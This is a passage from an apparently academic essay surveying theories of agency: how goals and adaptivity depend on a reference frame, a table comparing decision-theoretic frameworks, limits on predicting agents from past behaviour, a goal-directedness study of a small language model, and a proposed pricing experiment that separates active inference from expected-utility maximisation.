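- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can count as having the goal of setting it to 20°C, unless we have some principle that excludes such goals.
- A fixed rule that reacts to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

They call this set of choices a reference frame, but they have not yet given a formal definition or a proof. Agency could depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact, as a train passenger's speed is. We can measure that speed relative to the train or the ground, and once we choose, there is a right answer. But physicists know how to convert between frames, and nobody has worked out a similar conversion for agency.

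The frame for a practical test depends on the test's purpose. To judge how much oversight an AI system needs, *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) scores it on five kinds of observable behaviour that courts and philosophers associate with intent: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the score for purpose runs from 0 for purely reactive behaviour to 4 for self-directed agency across contexts. Designers can influence the scores by choosing, for example, how much the system remembers and how far ahead it plans.

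Hallgren's slime mould shows how much the choice of frame can affect a model's predictions. A control theorist might describe the density $\rho_i$ of living material in each tube of the mould by

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha\,(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_j (\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

where $\rho_i^*$ is a set point related to the available food and the sum covers the neighbouring tubes. This model predicts that the mould recovers from disturbances but learns nothing from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist treats each region of the mould as a small agent, and expects it to adapt to disturbances it has never met. A computer scientist sees a search algorithm, and predicts how the solution time grows with the size of the maze. Hallgren reports that different predictions hold in different contexts.

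The equation also leaves out part of the difficulty. If every tube had the same set point, they would all end up with the same density, and the mould would not pick out a path. The set points must therefore already reflect which tubes lead to food. Similarly, a theory that takes goals as given can leave the most interesting part of the behaviour unexplained.

### What researchers have asked for

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) points out that the field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. A particular algorithm such as Q-learning is only one way to build an agent. The paper argues that without a standard model, researchers struggle to define families of agents precisely or to study in general how limited resources affect them.

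*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) supplies part of such a model. It treats the interaction as three prediction problems. Predicting observations from actions describes the environment, predicting actions from observations describes the agent, and predicting both together describes the whole system. For each problem, it defines the smallest model that predicts as well as possible, which gives agents and environments the same kind of description. But a minimal model of an agent's behavior need not include the agent's goals or how much computation it uses.

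In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger call for a theory that predicts which decisions are too hard for a system with given resources. We need such predictions to infer what an agent wants. When a law student fails an exam, for example, we blame a lack of ability if the student has a poor memory, but suspect a lack of interest if the student's memory is excellent. They add that a successful theory would speed up AI research by making some machine learning experiments unnecessary, and they are unsure whether that would make the world safer.

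UK AISI wants to forecast powerful AI systems. It lists three current methods: extrapolating from existing models, computing equilibria for agents with unlimited computing power, and computing the best strategies for agents with limited computing power. It then asks whether any other approach predicts meaningfully different behaviour. Selection models of training are a candidate, though so far they have accounted only for simple traits such as answer length.

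These demands, together with the failures of the two classical theories, suggest eight properties that a satisfactory theory should have:

- **Limits:** it accounts for the agent's time, memory and computation.
- **Endless learning:** it applies to agents that never settle on a final policy.
- **Wrong models:** it doesn't assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.
- **Self-reference:** it covers agents that reason about themselves or about predictions of their own choices.
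- **Changing goals:** it explains where goals come from and how they change.
- **Other learners:** it covers environments that adapt to the agent.
- **Parts and wholes:** it relates the behaviour of a group to that of its members, and the behaviour of an agent to that of its components.
- **Testable predictions:** some possible behaviour would count against it.

The table compares the main frameworks, and its ratings are judgements. "Handles" means a framework has a definition or theorem made for the property. "Partly" means it covers special cases or relies on something the designer must supply.

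| Framework | Handles | Partly | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | – | Other learners | Choices contain no cycles |
| Control theory | – | Limits, endless learning, wrong models, changing goals | Errors stay within a stated range |
| Bounded optimality | Limits | Wrong models | No other program does better on the same machine |
| Information costs | – | Limits, endless learning, wrong models | Odds of the better option grow exponentially with the stakes |
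| Active inference | – | Endless learning | Agents give up reward for information |
| Inductive agents | Endless learning, wrong models, self-reference | Limits, other learners, parts and wholes | Nothing about any finite period |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Wrong models | Endless learning, self-reference, other learners | Average reward approaches the best guarantee |
| Continual learning | Endless learning | Limits, wrong models | Agents that stop learning fall behind |
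| No-regret learning | Endless learning, other learners | Limits, wrong models | Long-run frequencies of play |
| Selection models | Changing goals | – | Traits that go together with reward spread |
| Shards and coalitions | Parts and wholes | Changing goals | Some agents refuse a swap in both directions |

Some of these entries depend on extensions of the basic theory. In the simplest version, an agent penalized for using information doesn't learn, but *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) derives one that does. That agent keeps a mixture of policies, one for each environment it might be in, and updates their weights by Bayes's rule. It treats its observations as evidence about the environment, but not its own past actions, because it chose those itself.

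Selection models are the only ones that handle changing goals, but they help little with most of the other properties. Combining them with another framework is difficult because regret and bounded optimality both compare an agent with a better one by a fixed standard. If training changes the agent's goal, the theorist has to decide whether to judge the agent by its old goal, its new goal or the designer's.

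### Properties that conflict

A theory that covers more kinds of agent usually predicts less about each. Suppose an agent makes four yes-or-no choices. One framework allows all 16 patterns of choices and another allows only two, and each treats the patterns it allows as equally likely. Observing one of those two patterns favours the narrower framework by 8 to 1, while observing any other pattern refutes it. The definition of the inductive agents is extremely general, since it is compatible with any behaviour over a finite period.

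Changing goals create the same problem, because a theorist could explain any surprising action by saying that the agent's goal changed. Orseau and colleagues avoid this with a model in which the chance of a new goal at step $t$ is only $1/(t+1)$, so an explanation that needs many changes has a low probability. A theory with shards or coalition members could likewise penalize each one added.

Self-reference limits prediction more directly, because an agent that reads a forecast of its next choice can do the opposite, as in the offer that pays only if the agent refuses it. Forecasters can avoid this by hiding the forecast or by predicting something the agent has no reason or no power to change, such as its average reward over a long period.

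An agent's goals are harder to identify when other learners are present. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To infer each mouse's goal, an observer has to model what that mouse believes about the other, including what it believes the other believes. The computation soon becomes intractable, even though each mouse would be easy to understand alone.

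### What behaviour can't reveal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even perfect knowledge of an agent's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. This holds even when the agent maximises expected utility, its utility is known, and it knows exactly what each of its decisions leads to in the setting where it was trained.

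Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. A works for all of these patients, and B for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. The AI therefore prefers A. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. It seems obvious that the AI will still choose A.

But patients whose blood pressure was good to begin with may differ from the rest in other ways, such as fitness. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to the treatments after taking the drug. B might work for all of them and A for none, in which case B would cure 80% of all patients and A only 40%. Or A might cure everyone and B only 20%. Both fit the training data perfectly, and the AI may believe either. If the cure rates in the first group stayed the same, an observer could rule out that B is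 better overall only if more than two thirds of patients had good blood pressure in training.

In general, too, an observer can sometimes rule out a decision, especially after seeing the agent in several environments. But if the agent is told only that the setting has changed, and not how, its past behaviour never rules out any decision. Weaker assumptions about the agent make prediction harder. In the medical example, A could be worse than B by up to 40 percentage points. This bound rises to 55 points if the AI's beliefs about the training data may be slightly wrong, and to 64 points if the AI pursues a substitute for recovery that matches real recoveries at least 90% of the time. If nothing connects the AI's real goal with the one we observe, we can't infer anything from its behaviour about its choices in the new setting.

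This is consistent with the proof that a competent agent's policy reveals a model of its environment, because that model describes the environment as it is, and the drug changes how the environment works. A theory that predicts behaviour in new settings therefore needs other evidence, such as experiments that change the setting or the agent's training history or internal workings.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it tried to reach a goal square on grids of different sizes. The model made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. This suggests that difficulty caused the mistakes, rather than a preference for certain directions. They also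 reconstructed a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal from its internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map.

One change that did affect the model was adding a key that opened nothing to the grid. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short, the model took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. The goal of reaching the square doesn't explain this on its own, but a habit of collecting keys, which are usually useful in games, would.

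### A test on the last day of business

Experiments like this can distinguish between two frameworks when the frameworks predict different behaviour. For example, an active inference agent values information that nobody will use, whereas an expected utility maximiser doesn't, and the shop provides a simple test of this difference.

Suppose a language model sets a shop's price for one day at €11, €12 or €13. Each unit costs the shop €4. Demand at price $p$ is either $88 - 4p$ or $112 - 6p$, with equal probability and no noise. At €12 the shop sells 40 units under both curves, so it earns €320 and the model can't tell which curve is right. At €11 or €13 the model could tell from the sales, but expected profit falls to €315. The information is worthless because the shop closes for good that evening.

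A model may still choose €11 or €13 by mistake or because it is risk-seeking, so the experiment needs a control. The control differs only in that a market report reveals the demand curve at closing time, whatever price the model charged. The possible profits are the same, but no price gives more information than another.

An expected utility maximiser that sometimes makes mistakes should choose €11 or €13 equally often in both versions. An active inference agent should choose them more often when there is no report. Learning which of two equally likely curves is right gives $\ln 2$ nats of information, so under the usual exponential rule the odds of choosing €11 or €13 should double. If the model chooses them in 10% of control runs, active inference predicts about 18% without the report. The experimenter could score the two predictions as Orseau and colleagues score agents and devices. With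 the control rate known, about 270 runs would on average favour the correct prediction by 1,000 to 1.

The model must also be able to use information when it matters. In a third version, the shop stays open for ten days and there is no report. A trial on the first day costs €5 and raises expected profit by €3 on each of the other nine days, so it is worthwhile under both frameworks. If the model doesn't try another price, it may not understand the problem, and its behaviour on the last day would be weak evidence for or against either framework.

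A doubling of the odds could still have another cause. The model might have learned a habit of experimenting in training, where experiments usually help, much as gpt-oss-20b seems to have a habit of collecting keys. To check this, the experimenter can use four equally likely demand curves, with slopes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 units per euro, that all give 40 sales at €12. A trial still costs €5 on average but now provides twice as much information, so active inference predicts that the odds will be four times as high as in the control. A habit of experimenting gives no reason to expect this further increase.
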